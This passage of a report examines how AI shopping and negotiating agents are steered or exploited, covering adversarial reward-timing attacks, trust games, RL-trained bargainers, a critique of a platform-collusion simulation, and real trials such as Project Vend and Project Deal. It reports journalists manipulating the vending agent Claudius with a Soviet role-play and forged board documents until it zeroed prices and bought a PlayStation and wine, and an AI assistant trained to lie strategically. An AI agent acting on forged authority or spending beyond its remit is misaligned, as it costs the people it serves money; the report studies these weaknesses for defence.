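Steering a model's choices does not necessarily reduce the number of coins it collects. A model that always visits Planet X collects exactly 25 coins, and one that picks at random also collects 25 on average. Gemini 1.5 chose Planet X on 94 percent of trips, so it visited Planet Y about six times per run. It could have missed at most six of X's coins and found at most six of Y's, so its average total must have been between 19 and 31. Zhang and colleagues scored the attack by the share of trips to X, and readers cannot tell from that share where in the range the total fell.

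Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did measure the cost for people. Against the hand-written algorithm, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. At one cent per reward, the difference is 3.4 cents. Some of this difference may exist because finding rewards led people to divide their choices evenly, since a person who happens to find rewards on both sides has a reason to keep trying both.

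Following the adversary's lead is not clearly irrational either. If Planet X has paid several times and Planet Y never has, a sensible explorer who assumes fixed odds will favor X. Sticking with one planet is even a good strategy when the odds really are fixed and unequal, as in a second test by Wang and colleagues, where one planet paid 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. At their best settings, the three models collected 73 to 74 coins, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing the better planet.

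The habit loses the model coins when someone can make the favored option worse after the model has settled on it. To measure this loss, an experimenter could let the target pay only 15 times and the other planet 35 times. A model that still always chose the target would collect 20 fewer coins than one that always chose the other planet. The experiment would then measure how much a model loses by being steered, which is a lower bound on how far it can be exploited.

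### The trust game

Zhang and colleagues' second task has a clearer financial cost. The model plays an investor who receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends x of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples x, and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled amount. In each round,

investor's earnings = 20 − x + 3rx,

trustee's earnings = 3(1 − r)x.

The investor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives. An investor who never invests ends up with 200 units, while two players who trust each other fully can share 600.

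The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. One version learned to maximize its own earnings. In Dezfouli and colleagues' earlier experiment with people, this kind of adversary began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned an average of 273 units from people, while the version trained on GPT-3.5 earned 377 from that model.

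GPT-3.5 very probably lost money. If it invested S units over the whole game, the two players together earned 200 + 2S. Its adversary earned 377 of those units, which left GPT-3.5 with 2S − 177. GPT-3.5 would have had 200 units if it had never invested, so it lost money unless it invested more than 188 of them. Gemini 1.5 did better and earned 224 units to its adversary's 205. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that their adversaries had to keep tempting them with high repayments and finished with less than the models did.

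That caution hurts both players when the trustee is fair. A second version of the adversary learned to equalize the two players' earnings. People kept investing and both sides did well, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested less each round even when the trustee repaid them moderately, so both sides earned little. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would be hard to cheat but would also miss profitable long-term contracts.

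GPT-3.5 was the hardest model to steer between the planets but lost the most to a selfish trustee, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were easy to steer but hard for the trustee to exploit. So how easily an adversary can steer a model is a poor guide to how much money its principal could lose.

### Who could run such an attack

The adversary in the planet task decides when the model gets a reward, which few real counterparties can do. A platform comes closest, because it can decide when an agent receives a coupon, a quick refund or fast delivery. The attack also works only if the agent remembers these results. A shopping agent that starts every session with no memory of earlier ones would have no early reward to influence its later choices.

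Collecting the data from a commercial model would be easy, since 200 runs of 100 trips are enough. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed how adversaries steer people in this kind of task and found that 36 percent of people resisted. A person's earlier choices helped predict whether they would resist. George and colleagues propose detecting manipulation by fitting a very small network to each user's choices and checking whether the user's habits have drifted outside the normal range. A company could try the same check on its agents' purchase records, although the evidence for it comes from people.

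### Attacks on reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues attacked models that are now several generations old and had to answer with one letter or number, without writing out any reasoning. A model that can reason might notice that it has not checked Planet Y for 40 trips. Nobody appears to have published a test of the planet attack on a reasoning model.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, in which teams of three people answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, the team divided points among its members and the assistant, and kept the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75 percent of the time for the first ten rounds. It then began an attack, using a model of how people's trust changes to choose when to lie, and it lied by backing the team's most accurate member when that person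 was wrong. Musaffar and colleagues then replayed the games to four language models, which divided the points themselves. All four scored significantly lower during the attack, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, partly because they had scored highest before it.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the attacker always gave a wrong answer when all three people were wrong, so no division of the points could have scored anything in those rounds. But the attacker had learned only from people, and one trained on the language models might have done more damage.

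### Adversaries trained to bargain

When the target is a language model, an adversary can practise on the model itself instead of an imitation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game in which two players exchange messages and then each ask for a number of coins. If together they ask for more coins than there are, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, and the roles swap in the next round. If the player who values the coins less always leaves them to the other, each earns 100 points over the two rounds. If one player always asks for all ten while the other keeps cooperating, the greedy player earns 105 points and the cooperative one 50.

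Piche and colleagues found that greedy agents trained by reinforcement learning could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, when it was set to reason only briefly. They also trained an agent that cooperates but stops cooperating when the other player is greedy. In one example, this retaliation would reduce the greedy player's earnings from 105 to 55, so greed would no longer be worthwhile. New adversaries trained against this agent failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

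A trained buyer can also take money from a current reasoning model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized Qwen3 model to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer's reward was the share of the available gain it captured, with zero for no deal and a penalty for offering more than its budget. Nobody told it about anchoring, but within about 12 rounds of training it learned to make very low opening offers. It then bid too low, and many negotiations failed. Later it learned to combine low offers with persuasion and reached a deal about 90 percent of the time.

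In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product with a list price of $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and settled at $56. After training, it opened at $10, called $30 its best offer and got the product for that price. In the deals it completed across 128 test products, the trained buyer captured 84 percent of the gain, compared with 24 percent before training and 44 percent for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning.

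The buyer also did well when the seller was GPT-5.4, a model it had never practised against. Counting failed negotiations as zero, it captured 41 percent of the gain, while a GPT-5.4 buyer captured 18 percent. The trained buyer closed 75 percent of its negotiations and the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 percent. Subtracting each buyer's share from its deal rate shows that the seller kept about 73 percent of the gain against a copy of itself and 34 percent against the trained buyer, partly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. On a product with $40 to divide, the seller's average profit would fall from about $29 to $14.

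Here a model with high reasoning lost money, which the planet task could not show. The result does not identify the weakness, because the seller may have anchored on the low offers or reasonably taken them as a sign of a small budget. Liu and colleagues partly protected the original Qwen3 seller by telling it to refuse nearly all offers, which cut the trained buyer's average share from 77 to 12 percent. But a GPT-5.4 buyer got almost nothing from the seller told to do this, so a firm that gave its agent this instruction would probably lose many ordinary customers.

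## A market model in which platforms and sellers learn to exploit a biased shopper

In an online shop, the platform and the sellers can sway the same shopping agent in different ways. The platform arranges the products and awards badges, while each seller writes a description and may pay for a better place. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University simulated such a shop to see how much buyers lose when the platform and sellers both learn which tactics are profitable. Affonso calls the outcome vertical tacit collusion, vertical because a platform and its sellers do not compete with each other and tacit because they never communicate. The shopper is a formula with built-in biases, and the simulation contains no language model. Simulating millions of purchases therefore takes little computing, but every result depends on the numbers in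 the formula.

### The shop and the formula

Six sellers offer one product each, and the shopper must buy one of these products in every round. Quality and price are abstract numbers, so one unit will stand for $100 here.

| Seller | Worth to the buyer | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $49.00 | $41.00 | $34.00 |
| 2 | $75 | $44.50 | $30.50 | $32.50 |
| 3 | $60 | $41.00 | $19.00 | $31.00 |
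| 4 | $45 | $37.50 | $7.50 | $29.50 |
| 5 | $30 | $34.00 | −$4.00 | $28.00 |
| 6 | $20 | $32.00 | −$12.00 | $27.00 |

The shopper gives product i the utility

U_i = 0.15·q_i − 0.30·p_i + B_i,

where q is quality and p is price, both in the original units (0.90 and 0.49 for the best product). B is the sum of four biases.

| Bias | Amount added to utility | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.90 in the top three places, another 0.40 in first place, 0.15 in last place | Platform |
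| Endorsement | 1.20 for a badge, −0.35 for a "Sponsored" label | Platform for the badge; the label follows from a seller's bid |
| Description | 0.50 per level of effort, up to three levels, with full effect in first place and about half in the middle | Seller |
| Decoy | 0.40 if the platform adds a decoy that favors the product | Platform |

A conditional logit then converts these utilities into purchase probabilities. Allouah and colleagues also fitted a conditional logit to the choices real language models made in their mock shop, ACES.

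In the baseline fair market, the platform ranks products by quality, the best product has the badge, and sellers neither bid nor polish their descriptions. The best product's utility is 0.135 − 0.147 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 1.20 = 2.49, and it gets about 61 percent of purchases. Consumer surplus, the value of what the shopper bought minus its price, averages 0.303, or $30.30 per purchase.

### How the platform and the sellers learn

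In each round, a seller chooses how much effort to put into its description (0 to 3) and how much to bid for a better place (0 to 2). The platform chooses a weight w for bids and ranks the products by the score

(1 − w)·q + w·b/2,

where b is the seller's bid. It also picks one of four rules for awarding the badge and decides whether to use a decoy. This gives each seller 12 possible actions and the platform 32.

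Both use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each learner keeps a table that estimates how profitable every action is in every state of the market, where the state is a rough record of recent bids and description effort. After taking action a in state s and earning r, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.12·[r + 0.90·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the estimate for the best action available there. Suppose a seller's estimate for an action is 0.20, the action earns 0.34, and the best next action also has an estimate of 0.20. The new estimate is 0.20 + 0.12 × (0.34 + 0.18 − 0.20), or about 0.24, so the seller becomes more likely to repeat the action. Learners take a random action 25 percent of the time at first and 2 percent by the end. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds for each condition and measured surplus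 over the last 8,000 rounds.

### Learning separately and together

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | In dollars | Change from the fair market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | $30.30 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | $22.20 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | $33.30 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | $19.10 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects simply added up, joint learning would cost buyers 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4 percent of their surplus. It costs them 37.1 percent, so the extra harm from learning together is

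37.1 − (27.0 − 9.6) = 19.7 percentage points.

The platform gains little from this. It earns $2.70 per purchase, while buyers lose $11.20 and the sellers together lose $7.

Sellers' efforts to sway the shopper help buyers in the model. Affonso explains that better sellers earn more per sale and can therefore spend more on their descriptions. But descriptions cost sellers nothing in the model's payoff rule, so it is more likely that buyers gain because a polished description has the most effect in first place, where a platform that ranks by quality puts the best product. Under the formula, maximum effort by all six sellers would raise the best product's share of purchases from 61 to 71 percent and surplus to $33.70, close to the simulated $33.30.

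The platform's ranking rule matters because sellers' effort on descriptions amplifies the advantage of whichever product is ranked first. This helps buyers if that product is the best one and hurts them if it is a bad one. When the platform and the sellers both learned, the best seller's share fell to 35.6 percent and the worst seller's rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent. Affonso, who calls the platform a gatekeeper, tested the ranking rule's effect by fixing the weight on bids while the sellers learned. At weights from 0 to 0.67, the sellers' learning raised surplus by 7 to 9 percent. At a weight of 1, where quality no longer counts, surplus fell by 69 percent. Affonso concludes that any quality signal in the ranking seems to be enough to protect buyers.

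### Bids that rarely pay

That conclusion depends on the price of bidding, which is too high for almost every seller to benefit. A seller who bids 1 and wins the sale pays $30, which is more than the margin of sellers 4, 5 and 6. Seller 1 would keep $4 per sale instead of $34, so it would have to sell more than eight times as often to benefit. A bid of 2 costs $60 and loses money for every seller.

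The platform's revenue confirms that bids were rare. It receives $15 for each level of the winner's bid, so average revenue of $2.70 means the average winning bid was 0.18. At least 82 percent of sales therefore went to sellers who had bid nothing.

This gives a different explanation for the sudden change between 0.67 and 1. At a weight of two thirds, a bid of 1 would raise the worst product's score to 0.40, above the best product's 0.30 without a bid. The price of the bid, rather than the quality signal, therefore keeps a bad seller from buying first place in the simulation at that weight. When nobody bids, the ranking follows quality at every weight below 1, but at exactly 1 all the products tie and the program's tie-breaking rule determines their order. A real platform would presumably set a price that sellers were willing to pay, and ranking partly by bids could then harm buyers.

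A more basic problem with the platform-only result is that the platform has nothing to learn from. It earns money only from bids, and sellers in that condition never bid, so every action earns it nothing. The paper's table lists its revenue as 0.000, yet Affonso writes that the platform learns to weight bids heavily. The drop in surplus to $22.20 more likely occurs because the platform, which was set to help buyers in the baseline, now chooses arbitrarily. Under the formula, taking the badge away from the best product would alone lower surplus to $22.60. Since the 27.0 percent does not measure learned exploitation, the 19.7 points of extra harm calculated from it do not measure what the paper says they do.

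A variant in which the platform also takes a commission on every sale is more informative, because the platform then has a reason to care what the shopper buys in every condition. With a 5 percent commission, joint learning reduced surplus by 22.2 percent. The extra joint harm was 25.2 points, so the separate effects must have added up to a benefit of 3 points. This is better evidence that platforms and sellers can together do harm they would not do separately. But the total harm fell to 14.3 percent at a 10 percent commission and 10.0 percent at 20 percent, and Affonso puts typical commissions at 10 to 30 percent. The paper attributes the decline to thinner seller margins. Another likely reason is that the better products cost more in this market, so a platform paid by commission earns more when the shopper buys them.

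Affonso ran 82 variations. Each of the eight learning algorithms tested produced between 12.5 and 19.7 points of extra harm, so the result is unlikely to be specific to Q-learning. However, if sellers never bid, the platform has nothing to earn under any algorithm. Joint harm also varied with the number of sellers. It was 17.3 percent with four sellers, 37.1 percent with six and 20.4 percent with 36. The headline figure comes from the six-seller market, which had the most harm of the five market sizes tested.

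### Where the numbers come from

The paper describes all its bias values as conservative, taken from the low end of the evidence. Three of them can be checked against the coefficients Allouah and colleagues measured in ACES.

| Effect on utility | Affonso's formula | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the page | 0.90, plus 0.40 in first place | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
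| Badge | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

The values are plausible for some models but not consistently low. The penalty for sponsored products is larger than the one found in any of the three models, and the position effect is far too strong for Gemini. Affonso writes that all three models chose from the top half of the page 77 percent of the time, but that figure is right only for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's was about 59 percent. If all products were identical, Affonso's formula would give the top three places 73 percent of purchases.

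The values for badges and sponsored labels, and the size of the decoy effect, come from studies of people, though Affonso also cites Itzhak and colleagues as evidence that language models show the decoy effect. The description effect draws on research with language models but looks strong. For a product in first place, one level of effort would raise its share from 10 to 15.5 percent, and three levels would raise it to 33 percent. In ACES, rewriting a product's title raised its share by only a few points on average.

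The formula differs most from real models in the small weight it gives quality. Going from the worst product to the best adds only 0.105 to utility, and the higher price cancels about half of that. In ACES, a rating 0.1 stars higher added between 0.49 and 0.83. Affonso infers from the 77 percent figure that position matters eight to ten times as much as quality and price, but that figure describes listings that differ only in position, so it can't show how a model weighs position against quality.

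As a result, the shopper buys almost at random when its biases are set to zero. It chooses the best product 17.1 percent of the time and the worst 16.2 percent. Its average surplus is about $14, less than the $19.10 that the biased shopper gets when both the platform and the sellers exploit it. A rational shopper would buy from seller 1 every time and gain $41, although the paper uses "rational" to describe the unbiased shopper.

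### When more bias means less harm

Affonso left several documented biases out of the model and argues that including them could only strengthen the results, which would make the estimates a lower bound on the harm. The paper's results contradict this claim. Affonso ran the model with all 16 combinations of its four biases switched on or off to see which ones mattered. The table shows the harm from joint learning in eight of these combinations.

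| Biases switched on | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5% |
| Description | −10.3% |
| Endorsement | 22.1% |
| Endorsement and description | 14.0% |
| Position | 29.4% |
| Position and description | 27.8% |
| Position and endorsement | 38.8% |
| All four | 37.1% |

Adding the description effect to position lowered the harm from 29.4 to 27.8 percent, which could be chance, but adding the description effect to endorsement lowered the harm by 8 points. Position is the most harmful single bias. Switching it off and leaving the other three on reduces the harm from 37.1 to 13.6 percent, which eliminates about 63 percent of it. Affonso concludes that removing position would eliminate nearly 80 percent, but that figure is the harm from position alone (29.4 percent) divided by the harm from all four biases (37.1 percent), which doesn't measure the effect of removing position.

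Making every bias stronger can reduce the harm further. With biases at twice their original strength, buyers lost 16.5 percent of their surplus under joint learning, compared with 37.1 percent at the original strength. The paper explains that either the platform or the seller can then fully exploit the shopper alone. That could explain why joint learning no longer adds harm, but not why the total harm falls by more than half.

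These percentages also don't measure how much surplus the shopper ends up with. Each one compares an exploited shopper with a shopper who has the same biases in a fair market, and the fair-market surplus also depends on the biases. The formula gives that surplus for each strength of bias, and subtracting the reported harm gives the surplus the exploited shopper has left.

| Strength of all biases | Surplus in a fair market | Reported harm | Surplus after exploitation |
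|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $14.00 | −0.5% | $14.10 |
| One quarter | $17.90 | 10.9% | $15.90 |
| One half | $22.10 | 23.4% | $17.00 |
| Original | $30.30 | 37.1% | $19.10 |
| One and a half times | $36.10 | 19.9% | $28.90 |
| Double | $38.90 | 16.5% | $32.50 |

In this model, buyers do better the more biased their shopper is, even when others exploit its biases. A fair platform uses those biases to guide the shopper to the best product, and even a profit-seeking platform places that product prominently some of the time. This helps only because the shopper barely responds to quality on its own. Reducing the bias by 75 percent would leave the buyer with $15.90 instead of $19.10, although Affonso presents the reduction as a way to avoid 26.2 points of harm.

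An agent that gave quality a realistic weight would probably do better without its biases. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether debiasing real agents is worthwhile, and its harm figures are not a lower bound on what buyers of real products could lose. A search found no revised version of the January 2026 paper and no published reply to it.

### Letting people overrule the agent

Affonso also tested what happens when buyers sometimes ignore the agent and choose the highest-quality product themselves. When they did this for 10 percent of purchases, the harm fell from 37.1 to 33.7 percent, and when they did it for half, it fell to 15.1 percent. Affonso concludes that human oversight offers limited protection.

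Oversight looks more protective in dollars than in percentages. A buyer who gains $41 on half of the purchases and $19.10 on the rest averages about $30, almost the same as in the fair market without oversight. The measured harm is still 15.1 percent because oversight raises the surplus in the fair market too. However, the test assumes that people who overrule the agent always find the best product. A buyer who has to do this for half of their purchases also saves little time by using an agent.

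### How real models compare

In a later study, Huang and Xiao simulated the car-rental market first with simple rules based on language models' measured behavior, and then with the models themselves. The rules predicted that customers without an assistant would pay $3.60 more per day once rental companies adapted to the assistants. With language models in every role, the increase was $0.40, and the confidence interval excluded $3.60. The rules correctly predicted the direction of each change but exaggerated how far the companies would go. Affonso's formula could be further off, because its values come from several models and from people, while these rules were based on the same models that took part in the market.

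*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested real language models in mock marketplaces where exactly one product best met the user's request. It compared a neutral version of each site with one that used eight common sales tactics to promote other products. On the neutral version of the general store, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason only briefly, bought the best product every time.

| Tactics in use | Best product bought |
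|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Hidden extra costs | 83.3% |
| Ranking that favors other products | 75.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The tactics overlapped instead of reinforcing each other. If the three in the table had worked independently, they alone would have left about 40 percent of purchases correct, but the model got 51.7 percent right against all eight. This does not support the assumption that a platform's and a seller's tactics together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. It does not refute that assumption either, because nobody in these marketplaces was learning and all the tactics promoted the same set of products.

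Control over the order of products strongly affected what the models bought. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success against all eight tactics to 90 percent in the small store. But in a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model with high reasoning bought the best product 90 percent of the time without the tactics and never in 50 attempts with them. It stopped on the first page every time. These results support the gatekeeper idea better than the simulation does, because the shopper was a real model that could recognize the best product when the site did not hide it.

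### Proposed remedies

Affonso argues that competition law would miss this kind of harm because it targets agreements, and a platform and its sellers can exploit shoppers without one. He or she proposes making platforms liable when their page designs make agents easy to exploit, requiring disclosure when an agent sees different information from a human visitor, and preventing one company from running a marketplace, ranking its products and supplying the shopping agent at the same time. These proposals address the platform's power over what agents see, and Li and colleagues provide evidence of that power. The simulation doesn't model any of the proposals, so it can't show which would work best.

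The fourth proposal is to certify that shopping agents resist bias before companies can sell them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also calls for certification, but to address a different risk, that competing firms' agents will keep prices high without an agreement. It argues that the law tolerates such behavior among people only because they find it hard to sustain. It acknowledges the objection that demonstrations with AI agents may overstate the danger in markets that have many firms or change quickly.

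A certificate that measured only resistance to bias would guide buyers poorly. The formula's unbiased shopper would pass, although it buys the worst product almost as often as the best. A useful test would also measure the value of what the agent buys, as Li and colleagues did by counting how often it found the best product. They also improved the agent by making it write down the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before paying. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success in the large store from zero to 80 percent, even though the platform kept using all its tactics.

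## AI agents trading with real people and real money

By December 2026, millions of people had agents that could spend their money, though normally only after the person approved each purchase. In October, Meta's chief executive told analysts that a quarter of the people who had set up Meta's Muse used it every day, and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He also said demand was so high that Meta had to work with its payment partner, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week. Without the number of purchases, these figures don't show how much Muse's users spend in total.

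OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. It added them to its $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*), but far fewer can have it buy things for them. Wallet, which lets an agent pay without seeing the user's card details, opened in November to US subscribers on the $100 plan. Those on the $20 plan got it in December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

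Both companies ask the user to approve every purchase. A Muse user approves the total in the chat, and at shops that don't accept Stripe's wallet, Stripe issues a card number that works only for that purchase. A Wallet user reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. These checks may become less common, because OpenAI expects people eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Since 2025, several trials have given agents this kind of freedom with real goods.

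### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages on Slack. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

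After about a month, Claudius had lost money. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from selling a large batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off. If an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

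Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, which would explain the discounts. The agent kept returning to them despite its stated goal of profit, so this tendency fits the definition of a bias. However, Anthropic did not compare Claudius with a model trained differently, so the cause remains a guess.

Eagerness to please explains the other mistakes less well. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, so it could sell at a loss without any pressure from a customer. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Ordering the drink would have pleased the customer and made $85.

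### Cost records, checklists and an AI manager

A later version of the shop did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and opened more machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

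Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but it kept changing the models, tools and instructions during the trial, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

A second Claude agent, Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive. It told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and never to accept a margin below 50 percent. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved roughly 89 percent of requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

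Refunds can cost a shop more than the discounts they replace. On a $10 item that cost the shop $5, a 20 percent discount reduces the profit from $5 to $3, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves the shop with a $5 loss. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so it probably had the same tendency to please people.

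Seymour also welcomed an engineer's proposal to fix the January price of 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would. At 80 cents, the top of one supplier's price range, the shop would have lost $60. It was charging nothing for taking this risk. The plan collapsed when a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

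### The newsroom machine

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try Claudius, its AI shopkeeper. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes how the newspaper's staff spent three weeks trying to get things for free. Claudius first ran on Sonnet 3.7, as it had in Anthropic's first trial. According to the full article, which To Vima reprinted, it kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined.

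One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist accused it of breaking a company rule he had invented about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt. The article's headline gives the figure as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

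After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as its manager. The new version refused to cut prices for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet story presented forged company documents, including notes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted this after some discussion, and everything was free again.

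These losses came mainly from the agents believing false claims. Anchoring played no obvious part, since the journalists were not haggling over a number. Eagerness to please may have contributed, but an honest employee might also obey a real board decision to stop charging. Their mistake was to accept the documents without confirming them with someone they had reason to trust.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the model lost track of its goals because the accumulated messages had filled its context window (the text it can take into account at once). That could explain why Claudius gave in after 140 messages. But a better memory alone would not have exposed the forgeries. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude it offers to customers, so the trial may overstate how easily those versions would give in.

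Sonnet 4.5 had resisted false advertising in Magentic Marketplace, but those claims were fixed texts about product quality. The journalists could try one story after another, and the forged papers were about who was in charge. A test that uses only fixed advertising claims may miss many of the ways a determined person can manipulate an agent in conversation.

### Losses without a trickster

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The trade article *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put the shop's revenue to date at $2,000.

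*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of another agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nobody had talked Mona into these orders, and no familiar bias explains them. A simpler explanation is that Mona did not take the café's equipment and menu into account. OpenAI's Operator also bought its $31 eggs without anyone persuading it to.

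These cases show that agents lose real money, but we can't calculate a rate of loss from them because nobody has published how many ordinary sales went well. The customers were also unusual, since Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave and the journalists treated it as a contest. Most shoppers would try less hard to exploit an agent, though a professional fraudster with more to gain might try harder.

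Journalists and companies are also more likely to report an agent giving away a PlayStation than one accepting a slightly bad price. An agent that overpays by 2 percent on a $200 purchase wastes $4, and a buyer who never sees the cheaper offer has no reason to complain. Small losses like this could add up to far more than the spectacular ones, but detecting them requires an experiment with a comparison group.

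### Claude agents bargaining for employees

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which 69 employees let Claude agents sell their belongings and buy other people's. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left an employee with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned.

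Anthropic secretly ran four versions of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods and money based only on the deals made in one of the Opus markets, so nobody lost money because of Haiku.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12 or 13 percent per deal. Over the five or six deals that the average participant took part in, the loss would total about $14. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The stronger model also did better in the laboratory negotiations, where GPT-5.2 outbargained GPT-5-mini.

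Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is less informative because the two groups did not buy the same items.

A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Haiku's lower opening price may have acted as an anchor, but the competing bids for Opus's ruby also widened the gap. The gap shows that Haiku was a weaker negotiator, but not that it was more biased.

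Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. But if one end meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, the ratings of Haiku's cheap sales and expensive purchases could have canceled each other out in the average.

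The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This difference is not statistically significant, but in such a small group, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for it to be. The survey is therefore fairly weak evidence that people cannot tell the two models' results apart. Many would still plausibly miss a difference of two or three dollars per item, especially outside an experiment, where nobody shows them what another model would have achieved.

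In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. In Vaccaro and colleagues' much larger set of negotiations, agents instructed to be dominant gained more per deal. Project Deal may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and its participants were volunteers trading with colleagues.

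### Price floors and spending limits

The simplest protection for a selling agent is a price floor in the checkout software. If an item costs the shop c and the owner wants to keep a share m of the price as margin, the software rejects any price below

c/(1 − m).

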